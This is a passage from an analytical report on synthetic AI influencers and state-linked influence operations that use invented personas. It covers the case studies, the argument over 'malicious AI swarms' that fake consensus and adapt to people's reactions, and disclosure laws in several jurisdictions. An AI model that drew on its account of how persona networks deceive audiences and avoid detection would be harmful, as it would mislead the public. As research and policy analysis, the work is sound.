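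Investigators learned more about other campaigns. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that in October two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, said Russia was trying to discredit candidates for Congress. The campaign used AI imitations of celebrities. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates. These campaigns used the identities of real people, so they are not evidence that Russia ran the invented Trump supporters.

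One possible link between a state and characters of this kind is Graphika's finding that four accounts with a history in Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation, had begun amplifying "MAGA-styled personas". But an account can amplify a persona without owning it, and the finding doesn't connect China to the 304 accounts.

American political groups also hid behind partisan websites that posed as independent local newspapers, as Capoccia (2026) describes in *Falsi giornali locali e slopaganda* ("Fake local newspapers and slopaganda"). One non-profit and an associated group spent about $400,000 promoting pro-Democratic articles on Facebook and Instagram, which drew around 40 million views. A group affiliated with a Republican fundraising committee launched six conservative sites. The political aim of all these sites is plain and journalists have named the sponsors, so they meet the tests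 much more clearly than the avatars do, although none needed an artificial person. The Facebook and Instagram promotion cost about a cent per view, which suggests that advertising can still reach a larger audience than a cheap avatar is likely to reach by luck.

### Jessica Foster and the crying soldiers

Jessica Foster was an invented American soldier whose Instagram account gained more than a million followers in about four months. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI*, a reprint from the Washington Post, describes pictures of her with Trump, Vladimir Putin and the footballer Lionel Messi, and in pillow fights with other female soldiers. The account carried no AI label. Her uniforms were inconsistent and could have belonged to a staff sergeant or a one-star general, and the US Army had no record of her.

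The account led followers to paid adult content. It first linked to OnlyFans, which removed the character's page because it requires creators to be verified human adults. The account then linked to Fanvue, a competitor that allows AI models and labels them. The Fanvue page nevertheless told customers that replies might take a while, "since i am not a robot".

The character deceived people and used political material, but the evidence of a political aim is weak and there is no evidence of coordination. It was one account with a fairly obvious way of making money, so it doesn't qualify as an influence operation. Yet it had about twenty times as many followers as the avatar that Trump reposted. Whether a deception meets the tests therefore indicates little about how many people it reaches.

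Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, was more worried about what such accounts could become. An anonymous owner who has attracted an audience with flirtatious posts and flags could start sending that audience wartime propaganda. Donovan said we don't know whether selling pictures of feet is "Jessica Foster's final form". Instagram has since suspended the account, according to AFP, but the same owner could be running many others.

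Fake soldiers can also do harm without changing anyone's politics. In *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, Tuquero (2026) found 11 accounts that mainly posted AI videos of distressed troops during the Iran war. In one video, a shivering soldier said she was helping to "make America great again" and asked viewers whether she had earned a follow. A charity for military families said the videos made relatives more anxious. One of the pages linked to a jobs site whose registered phone number had a history of fraud.

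The 11 accounts had a combined 174,000 followers but 29.6 million views, or about 170 views per follower. Most of those views probably came from the platforms' recommendations. An investigator who counted only followers would badly underestimate such a network's reach, whatever its purpose.

### Doublespeed and the line between selling and politics

Lakhani co-founded Doublespeed, which makes AI-generated influencers and uses them to promote products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the company. A hacker gained control of more than 1,000 of its smartphones and revealed at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts. 404 Media reports that these accounts often promoted products without the required notice that the posts were ads.

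In this case one company ran the accounts, so nobody has to infer coordination from matching captions. The accounts also had a commercial sponsor in whichever client was paying. As far as anyone knows, the only feature of an influence operation they lacked was a political aim.

Lakhani told the Times that Doublespeed had turned down political work from Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties, a decision he called "a moral compass thing". If true, this is to the company's credit, but it also means that political customers have already sought this service. Lakhani said many other companies were accepting such contracts, which he described as larger and "very tempting".

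A refusal like this is a real restraint while it lasts, but a new chief executive or a bad financial year could end it. Suppose that Petra, the invented woman with the face cream, belongs to a company like Doublespeed. If the company changed its policy, Petra could start complaining about immigration the next day, with the same face and the same followers. Followers who never knew that a company controlled her would have no way of knowing that its policy had changed.

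If many of the company's accounts broke a clear rule about disclosing ads, outsiders have little reason to rely on its voluntary promise about politics. A business might be careless about ad labels and still take such a promise seriously, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

Doublespeed may not have the final say over what its characters post. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm, Tries to Post Memes* describes at least the second breach of the company's systems, in which an intruder tried to make its accounts call Andreessen Horowitz the "antichrist". An intruder who wanted to promote a candidate might have used the accounts less conspicuously.

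Other obstacles would remain if a company dropped its policy. AI developers can cut off customers who break their rules on campaigning, and platforms can remove the accounts. Followers who came for skincare might leave if they got speeches. But these obstacles are less reassuring because they haven't stopped the undisclosed advertising. A sensible precaution would be to require companies that run hundreds of personas to keep records of their clients and what each client asked the characters to say. An investigator could then check the records for political clients.

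### State-linked operations that invented people

Operations with links to governments have used invented people for years. In 2024, OpenAI caught an Israeli operation using its models to create fictitious people and biographies for fake accounts. The table covers four more recent cases. The first is from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the second from its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and the last two from its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes the reach of the last two, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratings.

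| Operation | Invented people | Likely operator | Reach | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Ordinary Americans who blamed AI data centres for high electricity bills | A private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments | Little or no engagement with most posts | One |
| International Burke Institute | Apparently ordinary users who promoted a supposed think tank | Operators in Russia | Few views for typical posts; about 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | Low Three |
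| "Bogus Bylines" | Seven journalists who wrote about the US–Iran conflict | Unidentified operators in Iran, apparently working for hire | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little response to social media comments | Four for the articles, Two for the comments |
| "Dark Clark" | "Mia Clark", used to control a research centre | Operators in Russia | Some false stories led to fact-checks and official denials | Five |

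The fake crowds did worst. Seven invented journalists reached more people than a large group of invented Americans because real publications, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, printed their articles. The Russian research centre employed real people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI, which has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, has likewise found that operations which get material into real news outlets tend to reach more people than those that depend on fake social media accounts.

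Borrowed reputations don't guarantee an audience, though. The Burke Institute claimed the support of famous scholars, but the typical post got few views. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that at least three current and former Council experts were among the supporters it named, though they had never heard of the institute. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

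OpenAI's ratings are limited evidence. The company mostly catches operations that use its own models, and it has an interest in showing that it catches them. Some of its evidence comes from the operators' internal reports, and operators have a reason to exaggerate their success to their bosses. OpenAI itself doesn't take these reports at face value, because the "Dark Clark" operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

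Several of these cases suggest that a company can run an influence operation for profit. A private company probably ran the "Data Center Bandwagon" personas, and the Iranian articles looked like the work of a business for hire. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation targeting Africa and the UK that also appeared to be the work of a marketing company. The people who made the posts may have cared only about being paid, so an investigator has to find the client to tell such a company from an ordinary spammer.

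View counts can also be a poor measure of an operation that aims to silence people. If a dissident stops posting after a month of abuse, the operation has succeeded even if nobody else saw the abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" that seemed to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Much of its work aimed to silence critics of the government. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told the Associated Press there was "no chance" that Spamouflage would tip the balance in a real political debate, but thought it had been more effective at suppressing information by harassing members of the Chinese diaspora.

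### The argument about AI swarms

Most of the networks described so far repeated themselves clumsily. Schroeder and colleagues are concerned about future networks that don't. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once.

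Their argument starts from the fact that people use other people's opinions as evidence, and often weigh them more heavily than facts about the issue. This is sensible when the opinions are independent. Forty neighbours who separately conclude that a wind farm is too noisy probably know something. But if one office wrote all forty complaints, they are no stronger evidence than a single complaint, and perhaps weaker, since its staff may never have heard the turbines.

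Suppose that 30% of a town opposes the wind farm, and 60 residents comment on the local forum in the same proportions, so 18 object. If 40 invented residents also object, a reader sees 58 objections in 100 comments, and a minority looks like a majority. In a national debate with 6,000 comments, the same 40 personas would raise the share of objections only from 30% to about 30.5%. By this reasoning, a small swarm is more dangerous to a parish council than to a presidential election, and distorting a larger debate as much would take a far larger swarm or personas that each get much more attention.

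Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding engagement over authenticity. They also discuss the best-known counterexample, a 2016 Twitter campaign by a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff were expensive and slow, and that AI could test many more messages and run around the clock. AI campaigns might therefore be more effective, but this argument isn't evidence that any has been.

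The 304 avatars fall well short of this definition. Their captions were often identical, and at least one character's eye colour changed. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from the simpler cases of AI-assisted content production and centrally managed networks of synthetic personas. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and the software supplying volume and translation.

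Sceptics can point to many failures. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine AI-assisted operations and concluded from engagement figures that their ability to reach real audiences "remains limited". They think researchers largely overestimated how sophisticated AI would make such campaigns. The lips of Spamouflage's AI presenters didn't match their words, and a Russian-linked network of fake news sites sometimes published its AI instructions by mistake. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI can produce the content but doesn't put it in front of people in a credible way.

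This is a strong argument against assuming that more posts automatically mean more influence. It is weaker as a forecast, because researchers are more likely to expose operations that make mistakes.

It also applies less well to synthetic influencers who already have followers, as does Simon's similar point about attention. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts from a Russian content farm got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and concluded that the posting account's popularity was one of the main reasons. Jessica Foster's owner built a large audience in four months, apparently without a government's help. No public case yet combines an audience like that with a proven state sponsor, though each exists separately.

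Engagement figures may also miss people who get the message second-hand. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that in countries where few people are online, those who are include many journalists, officials and teachers, who may pass on what they read there as public opinion. Chatbots can also spread a campaign's claims. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who asked a chatbot about Talarico might have received those claims without ever seeing the video, and so would not be included in its view count.

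### Data on intent and effect

Contracts or written instructions would be the best evidence of intent, followed by financial records. For the 304 accounts, the useful financial records would show who paid to generate the videos and who received any income from them. TikTok could share its own records with independent researchers under strict privacy rules so that they could check the "zero indication" finding. It should also keep copies of what it removes, because deleting a suspicious network protects users but can destroy evidence of the network's purpose.

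Even without financial records, researchers could learn something about intent from how the owner reacted to failure. Suppose an account's political videos get 300 views each and its puppy videos get 30,000. A spammer should switch to puppies. An owner who keeps making the political videos for months probably wants something other than views. This test isn't perfect, because some spammers are slow to adapt and some political clients pay by the view, but a consistent pattern across hundreds of accounts would be hard to dismiss. Researchers could also check what the surviving accounts do now that the election is over. If they all start selling the same supplement, TikTok was probably right that the owner was after money.

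To measure the videos' effect, researchers would first need to know how many real people saw them, how often, and in which states or districts. 500,000 views could come from 500,000 voters, or from a few thousand frequent viewers and many bots. TikTok's removals might then offer a natural experiment. If it took down some accounts weeks before others, for reasons unrelated to their viewers, researchers could compare people who lost their favourite avatar early with similar people who could still watch theirs.

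The surveys should ask people what they think their neighbours believe and what they believe themselves. If Schroeder and colleagues are right about synthetic consensus, viewers' estimates of how many Americans support Trump should rise first, and their own opinions or willingness to disagree in public should change later. If even heavy viewers gave the same estimates as everyone else, the avatars created no illusion of a majority, and the case for treating them as spam would be much stronger.

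## What the law requires owners to disclose

Whoever owns the 304 pro-Trump avatars may have fooled many people without breaking any American disclosure law. Most rules that cover synthetic influencers apply only to advertising, and a video that just praises Trump isn't selling anything. When a post sells something, owners in most large markets have to disclose that it is paid for, and a growing number of places also require an AI label. Very few rules require owners to tell followers who controls the character.

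### That someone paid

In its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, explains how it treats paid recommendations. The Guides interpret a general ban on deceptive practices and are not binding in themselves, so to act against an advertiser who ignores them, the FTC still has to show that the advertiser deceived people.

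Petra, the invented woman with the face cream, counts as an endorser under the Guides even though she only appears to be a person. The advertiser must disclose any connection with an endorser that would affect how much weight people give the praise, unless the audience would expect the connection. Payment is the usual example, but ownership is a connection too. If the manufacturer had invented Petra and paid nobody, it would still need to disclose its link to her when she praised the cream. A company's own character has no sponsor to disclose, and this rule solves that problem only for posts that promote the company's products.

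One of the Guides' examples concerns a "dog influencer", a dog with its own social media account and many followers. A manufacturer sends the dog's owner a year's worth of coupons and asks the owner to feature its food in the dog's feed. The resulting posts are endorsements, even though the owner, rather than the dog, agreed to them. A synthetic influencer's situation is much the same, since a human makes the deal and the post appears under the character's name.

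Other examples limit the definition of an endorsement. An announcer known only as a drug company's spokesperson is not an endorser, because the announcer plainly speaks for the company. Lu of Magalu, whose name reveals her owner, resembles that announcer when she praises Magalu's shops. An obviously fictional scene, such as two shoppers chatting about detergent in a commercial, isn't an endorsement either. The cartoon singer who "loves" iced tea might fall under that exception, but a photorealistic woman describing her skin probably would not.

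The notice must be hard to miss. The FTC doesn't count a sponsorship disclosure that appears only on an influencer's profile page, because people who see the posts could easily overlook it. By the same standard, an owner could hardly rely on two words in a biography, such as Aitana López's "virtual soul", to correct a misleading ad. A platform's built-in ad label can also be too easy to miss, for instance if it appears for five seconds in small white text on a pale background.

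The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 similarly prohibits businesses from hiding the commercial purpose of a message when this could affect a purchase. Its blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes a trader posing as a consumer. This would cover accounts like Ya Lili, which present a delighted customer, if a trader turns out to run them. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar bans and lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

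### The supposed "double disclosure" rule

The FTC's Guides require advertisers to disclose unexpected connections, but they don't require an AI label as such. Some marketing blogs wrongly claim that the FTC requires two notices on every sponsored post by a synthetic influencer, one for the payment and one for the AI. Their advice is still sensible, because an advertiser might need an AI label to avoid deceiving people in a particular ad.

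Federal law is stricter than the blogs suggest, because two notices would not make a post like Petra's acceptable. The Guides require an endorser who claims to use a product to have really used it. They also treat it as deceptive to attach another person's image to an endorsement if the image misrepresents something important about the endorser. If a real customer's redness did fade and the agency put her honest words next to a picture of Petra's flawless cheeks, the post could still be deceptive about the results.

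The FTC's binding rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since 21 October 2024, prohibits a business from creating or selling a consumer testimonial that misrepresents whether the person giving it exists or has used the product. Petra's caption misrepresents both. A company that spreads such a testimonial about its own product also breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. The FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from businesses that knowingly break the rule.

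The rule targets invented customers, so it doesn't cover everything a synthetic influencer might post. If Petra only listed the cream's ingredients, readers would have less reason to take the post for a customer's experience. The rule also doesn't cover the woman in the raincoat ad, who makes no claims. Some American states now have laws that cover ads like hers.

### New York's law and its unsettled penalty

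New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) changed section 396-b of the state's General Business Law to require ads that include a "synthetic performer" to disclose it conspicuously. A synthetic performer is a digitally created figure, made with generative AI or a software algorithm, that is meant to look like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The requirement took effect on 9 June 2026, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*.

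The definition includes the words "software algorithm", so it covers more than the phrase "AI label" suggests. Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) notes that a digital human made with ordinary visual effects software can qualify. Lil Miquela may not, because she is recognisably computer-generated and Dapper Labs could deny that it meant her to look human.

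The duty to disclose falls on a business that deals in a product or service, produces or creates an ad for it, and actually knows that the ad contains a synthetic performer. This wording is awkward to apply to Petra's post, because the agency made the ad but doesn't sell cream, and the manufacturer sells cream but could argue that it only paid for the ad. A court might well decide that commissioning an ad counts as producing it. Proving knowledge would be easy if the manufacturer had chosen the agency for its invented people, but harder against a brand that bought a finished video and asked no questions.

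The law exempts audio ads and ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts ads for films, games and other expressive works, as long as they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) raises the question of how the law treats an AI-generated character from a television show when it appears in promotional material that isn't part of the show. The owner of a character with its own fictional life might try to stretch this exemption, but it would be difficult to extend it to ads for unrelated products such as face cream. Platforms and broadcasters are not liable for carrying an unlabelled ad.

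The law sets a penalty of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but it doesn't define a violation. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that penalties might accrue per advertisement, per placement, per day or in some other way. If Petra's manufacturer were liable for 200 unlabelled posts, published two a day for 100 days, it would have committed 200 violations if they are counted per advertisement, or 100 if they are counted per day.

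| What counts as one violation | Calculation | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each post | $1,000 + 199 × $5,000 | $996,000 |
| Each day with unlabelled posts | $1,000 + 99 × $5,000 | $496,000 |
| The whole campaign | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The method of counting violations is unsettled. Depending on the method, the total penalty could ruin a small cosmetics company or come to only five dollars a post, which many advertisers would willingly pay. The statute also doesn't name an enforcer or expressly allow consumers to sue, so lawyers expect the state's attorney general to bring any cases.

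### California's different definition

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026. *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (Governor of California, 2026) quotes him as arguing that people deserve to know "when the person selling them something isn't a person at all". The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026.

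California's law applies when a synthetic performer has a prominent role, such as demonstrating the product in the foreground or delivering the sales message. The notice must use wording close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". The law doesn't require actual knowledge, and it applies to anyone who creates an ad and has it published. That makes it harder for Petra's agency and the manufacturer to blame each other.

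A label policy written for California may not work in New York, or the reverse. California covers synthetic voices, so a podcast ad read by an invented woman would need a notice there but not in New York. California's definition also requires generative AI, so a realistic human built entirely with older animation software would need a notice only in New York. It's unclear whether California's law covers still photographs, the usual format for characters like Petra, because its definition of an advertisement begins with audio and video messages but ends with "other representation", which a court could read broadly or narrowly.

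California's enforcement may prove stronger. A breach counts as false advertising, and *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* (Jablon and Malouf, 2026) suggests that this could give private litigants a broader and more familiar way to sue. If a court finds that an ad breaks the law, a platform that receives the court's order must stop showing the ad in California and stop accepting money to spread it.

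Advertisers opposed the bill because it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* proposed a compromise modeled on the notices used for human actors. Advertisers in California don't have to disclose that every person in an ad is an actor, but they use notices such as "actor portrayal" when viewers might mistake an actor for a real customer. If the same test applied to synthetic performers, advertisers would have to disclose that Petra is synthetic, but not the woman in the raincoat. This makes sense if the harm is a false story about using the product, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks shoppers have a right to know whether a person is real.

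Federal law could still override both states' laws. In January 2026, Hilfer wrote in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* that a presidential executive order had made it unclear whether federal law would pre-empt New York's. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws or press Congress to replace them, but it can't repeal a state statute by itself, so an advertiser would be unwise to ignore New York's law in the hope that it will be overridden.

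### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's main rules on AI labels are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the Act's rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027. It left most of Article 50 on schedule, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies whose AI systems were already on the market got until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks to their output, a deadline that has just passed.

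The Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use those systems professionally. The company behind an image generator is a provider, and the agency that uses the generator to make pictures of Petra is a deployer. A deployer has to label a deepfake visibly by the time someone first sees it, and can't rely on an invisible mark that the generator embedded in the file.

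Petra is less obviously a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as realistic AI content that "resembles existing persons", objects or events and falsely appears authentic, but Petra resembles nobody in particular. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and specifically mention realistic AI-generated personas. That interpretation suits the purpose of the rule, since an invented face can deceive people as well as a copied one can. But the guidelines aren't binding, so an owner facing a fine could argue that "existing" covers only people who actually exist, and only the EU's Court of Justice could finally settle the matter.

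If the Commission's interpretation holds, most photorealistic AI influencers will need labels in Europe, even if their owners don't intend to deceive anyone. Owners must also consider how the content would appear to children, elderly people and others who are easier to mislead, if they are likely to be in the audience. A lighter rule for evidently artistic or fictional works lets the owner disclose the AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Ambiguous works don't qualify, so Petra's agency couldn't call the account fiction if viewers had no way of telling that it was. Characters that nobody could mistake for human generally fall outside the labelling rule, as does CGI made without AI.

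According to the Commission, a business that commissions an ad without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer, so the duty to label Petra would normally fall on her agency. Under New York's wording, the manufacturer seems more likely to be responsible. Different companies could therefore be at fault for the same unlabelled post in the EU and New York.

A separate part of Article 50 covers AI-driven personas that hold conversations. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Neuro-sama's developer could argue that it is obvious to anyone watching the stream, but Petra's developer could not argue this about private messages. This part of the Act would not apply if a member of the agency's staff properly reviewed and sent each AI-drafted reply, but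 it would still apply if staff merely had the option to step in.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that owners don't have to label content they generated before 2 August 2026. A follower who scrolls back through an account may therefore find labels on recent pictures of an invented woman but not on older ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities will handle most enforcement. The *Position Statement* from the think tank interface argues that disclosure is a useful first step but isn't enough on its own to protect people from AI persuasion.

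### The UK, China, South Korea and India

The UK has no equivalent of New York's law or Article 50, so the ASA's general test of whether an ad misleads still applies. A government consultation that opened in December 2024, mainly about copyright, asked whether AI-generated output should be labelled. British owners with followers in the EU may have to label their characters anyway, because Article 50 covers foreign deployers who direct their content at the EU or post a deepfake online that can be accessed worldwide.

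China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on nearly everyone who handles the content. AI services must add visible labels to realistic synthetic people and put hidden marks in the file. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must check for the hidden marks and warn the public about content that appears to be synthetic. Because services and platforms have duties too, an owner who ignores the rule could still be caught, which is less likely under laws that depend entirely on the owner.

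South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI services to label the results, with clearer notices for realistic fakes. It mostly doesn't apply to people who only use those services, such as an agency that generates pictures for its own characters. In December 2025 the government announced plans to make advertisers label AI-generated ads, which would apply to such agencies directly.

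India comes closest to the "double disclosure" rule that bloggers attribute to the FTC. Since 2021, the Advertising Standards Council of India, an industry self-regulator, has had guidelines requiring influencers to label paid posts. Virtual influencers must also tell consumers that they are not interacting with a real person. Since February 2026, amended government rules have required prominent labels on realistic synthetic content. They also require large platforms to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take steps to check the answers.

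### Who controls the character

An owner could comply with almost all of these AI rules and remain anonymous. The disclosure "No human performer is depicted" would be the same whether a cosmetics company, a political party or a foreign ministry owned the character.

European commercial law goes somewhat further. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires that the person on whose behalf a commercial communication is sent be clearly identifiable. If a post gives enough detail about a product and its price to count as an invitation to purchase, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also treats the identities of the trader and any other trader it acts for as material information. Mertens and Goetghebuer's "#FromTrader" proposal relies on the same directive. Readers of Petra's post should therefore be able to find out that the manufacturer is behind it. They are less certain to learn the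 agency's name or discover its dozen other characters.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing correspondence or making purchases, should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If a persona that answers followers' messages counts as an agent, its provider would have to build in something close to an owner disclosure. The Commission lists bots on social networks among the systems that must reveal they are AI, but it doesn't explain when a persona that chats with followers becomes an agent. An owner could also dispute the requirement to name the person behind the persona, because it appears in the non-binding guidelines rather than in the text of Article 50.

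New York's section 396-b already required a form of owner disclosure before the legislature amended it in 2025 to cover synthetic performers. Since 1965, it has required dealers who advertise property in a publication, or on radio or television, to make clear that they are dealers. If the publisher asks for a dealer's true name, or whether the dealer is acting for someone else, a false answer is a misdemeanour. The wording seems well suited to a dealer posing as a private seller in the classified ads. The amendment did not extend those identity questions to synthetic performers, so nobody has to ask Petra's agency whether it is acting as "principal or agent".

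The rules on identifying a business don't require a company to name the human performer behind a VTuber. The European Commission treats the company as the deployer and its employees as acting under its authority, so the duty to label doesn't fall on individual animators or writers.

### When the message is political

Suppose Petra stops selling cream for a week and posts, "I waited nine hours in A&E on Sunday. We have to close the border." The wait never happened, and no sponsor paid for the post. The agency's founder dislikes immigration and is using the account to reach its 200,000 followers.

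In the United States, the disclosure rules described above wouldn't apply to a synthetic influencer's political posts. The FTC regulates commerce, New York's law covers ads for products or services, and California's covers messages meant to get people to buy them. Federal election law requires notices on online political ads placed for a fee on another person's website or app, but a free post on one's own account doesn't count as such an ad. A campaign that secretly paid the agency would have to report the spending, but federal rules have not clearly required a notice on the influencer's post. Foreign governments face separate restrictions, which are hard to enforce while nobody knows who owns the account.

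In the EU, the agency would still have to label Petra's picture, because Article 50's deepfake rule applies even when nothing is being sold. AI-generated text that informs the public about politics also needs a label, unless someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. If the founder wrote the caption personally, Article 50 wouldn't require a label for the text, even though the story about the hospital would still be false.

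Since October 2025, an EU regulation has also required political ads to identify their sponsor. It covers paid political messages and the in-house publicity of political parties and campaigns, but not unpaid opinions expressed in a personal capacity. An agency that used an invented patient to spread its founder's views would probably argue that these were personal opinions. A regulator could answer that a company's campaign to influence an election is not personal, even if the company charged nobody for it.

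The AI Act has a similar exemption. A private individual who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media doesn't have to label them, unless they regularly earn money from the activity. In Europe, a spammer who ran an account like the pro-Trump avatars for regular income would therefore have to label its videos, while a sincere partisan acting in a personal capacity could post identical videos without a label. Nobody has publicly identified the avatars' owner, so outsiders couldn't tell which rule applied.

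The UK requires paid online political ads to carry a "digital imprint", a notice naming whoever is responsible for the material. Parties, candidates and registered campaigners must also put one on some of their unpaid posts. Petra's agency would need an imprint if it paid to promote the post as political advertising, but probably not if it published the post without paying to promote it. China's and India's AI labelling rules apply whatever the subject, but the labels don't identify the character's owner. In China, users must give platforms their real identity, so the authorities can find a character's owner more easily than its followers can.

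### The free-speech case for leaving gaps

The Chinese example is a good reason to hesitate before requiring every political character to name its owner. Some people criticise their government, employer or church through a cartoon because using their own names would be dangerous. A register of owners would greatly help investigators find foreign influence operations, but it would help officials find these critics just as much.

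American law strongly protects this kind of anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court valued her freedom to make her argument without giving her name. An individual who posts opinions about a school tax through an animated character does something fairly similar.

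Courts give governments more freedom to regulate advertising than political opinions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that a state may require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information that prevents deception. California's legislature evidently had this in mind when it described SB 1050's notice as a "purely factual commercial disclosure". A similar label on political opinions would face a much stricter test. Officials would also have to decide which posts were political, and they might notice unlabelled characters that mocked them sooner than ones that praised them.

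These arguments are much weaker for a company running a thousand characters than for an individual running one. McIntyre spoke only for herself and did not invent other people who agreed with her. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court also upheld disclosure rules for corporate spending on election ads, though it struck down limits on that spending. A law could exempt private individuals and require companies, parties and governments to put their names on the political personas they run. Legislators would need to treat small advocacy groups carefully, since a dissident organisation may also be a registered company. The law would do little about owners who lie or hide behind shell companies.

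The drawback of keeping the individual exemption is that an organised operation can pretend to be many private individuals. But people running such an operation are already lying about who they are and would probably ignore a labelling rule, while honest critics would obey it and lose their anonymity. The gap is harder to defend for openly commercial owners. If an agency must label Petra when she recommends a cream, it is hard to see why American law should let the agency pass her off as a real patient when she advocates a policy.

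### The rules side by side

The table shows what an owner must disclose to followers, rather than to a platform or regulator.

| Jurisdiction | That the speaker is artificial | That someone paid | Who controls the speaker | Unpaid political posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | No general label; invented customer testimonials banned | Yes | Only as a connection to the product | Generally nothing |
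| New York | Yes, in ads with a human-looking synthetic performer; audio exempt | Federal rules apply | No general rule for characters | Nothing under section 396-b |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes, in ads where an AI performer or voice is prominent | Federal rules apply | Not under SB 1050 | Nothing under SB 1050 |
| EU | Yes, for realistic AI personas if the Commission's interpretation holds, and for AI chats unless obvious | Yes | The business behind commercial messages; possibly the person behind an AI agent | AI label for professional owners; private individuals exempt |
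| UK | No specific rule, but silence may mislead | Yes | The trader, in an invitation to purchase | Imprint on some posts by parties, candidates and registered campaigners |
| China | Yes | Yes | No general rule for characters | AI label |
| South Korea | Yes, but the duty falls mainly on AI companies | Yes | No general rule for characters | Depends on the AI company's label |
| India | Yes, with a specific advertising guideline for virtual influencers | Yes | No general rule for characters | AI label on realistic content |

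## Whether owners comply and whether labels work

In spring 2026, consumer protection authorities around the world checked the posts of 228 influencers, 34 of them synthetic, for missing disclosures. The International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN), which connects more than 80 such authorities, coordinated the sweep. Hungary's National Authority for Trade and Consumer Protection took part, and its *Consumer protection authorities around the world have investigated the activities of influencers* reports that 65% of the synthetic influencers clearly indicated that they weren't human, but 53% of them posted commercial content that could give the impression that they had used the product.

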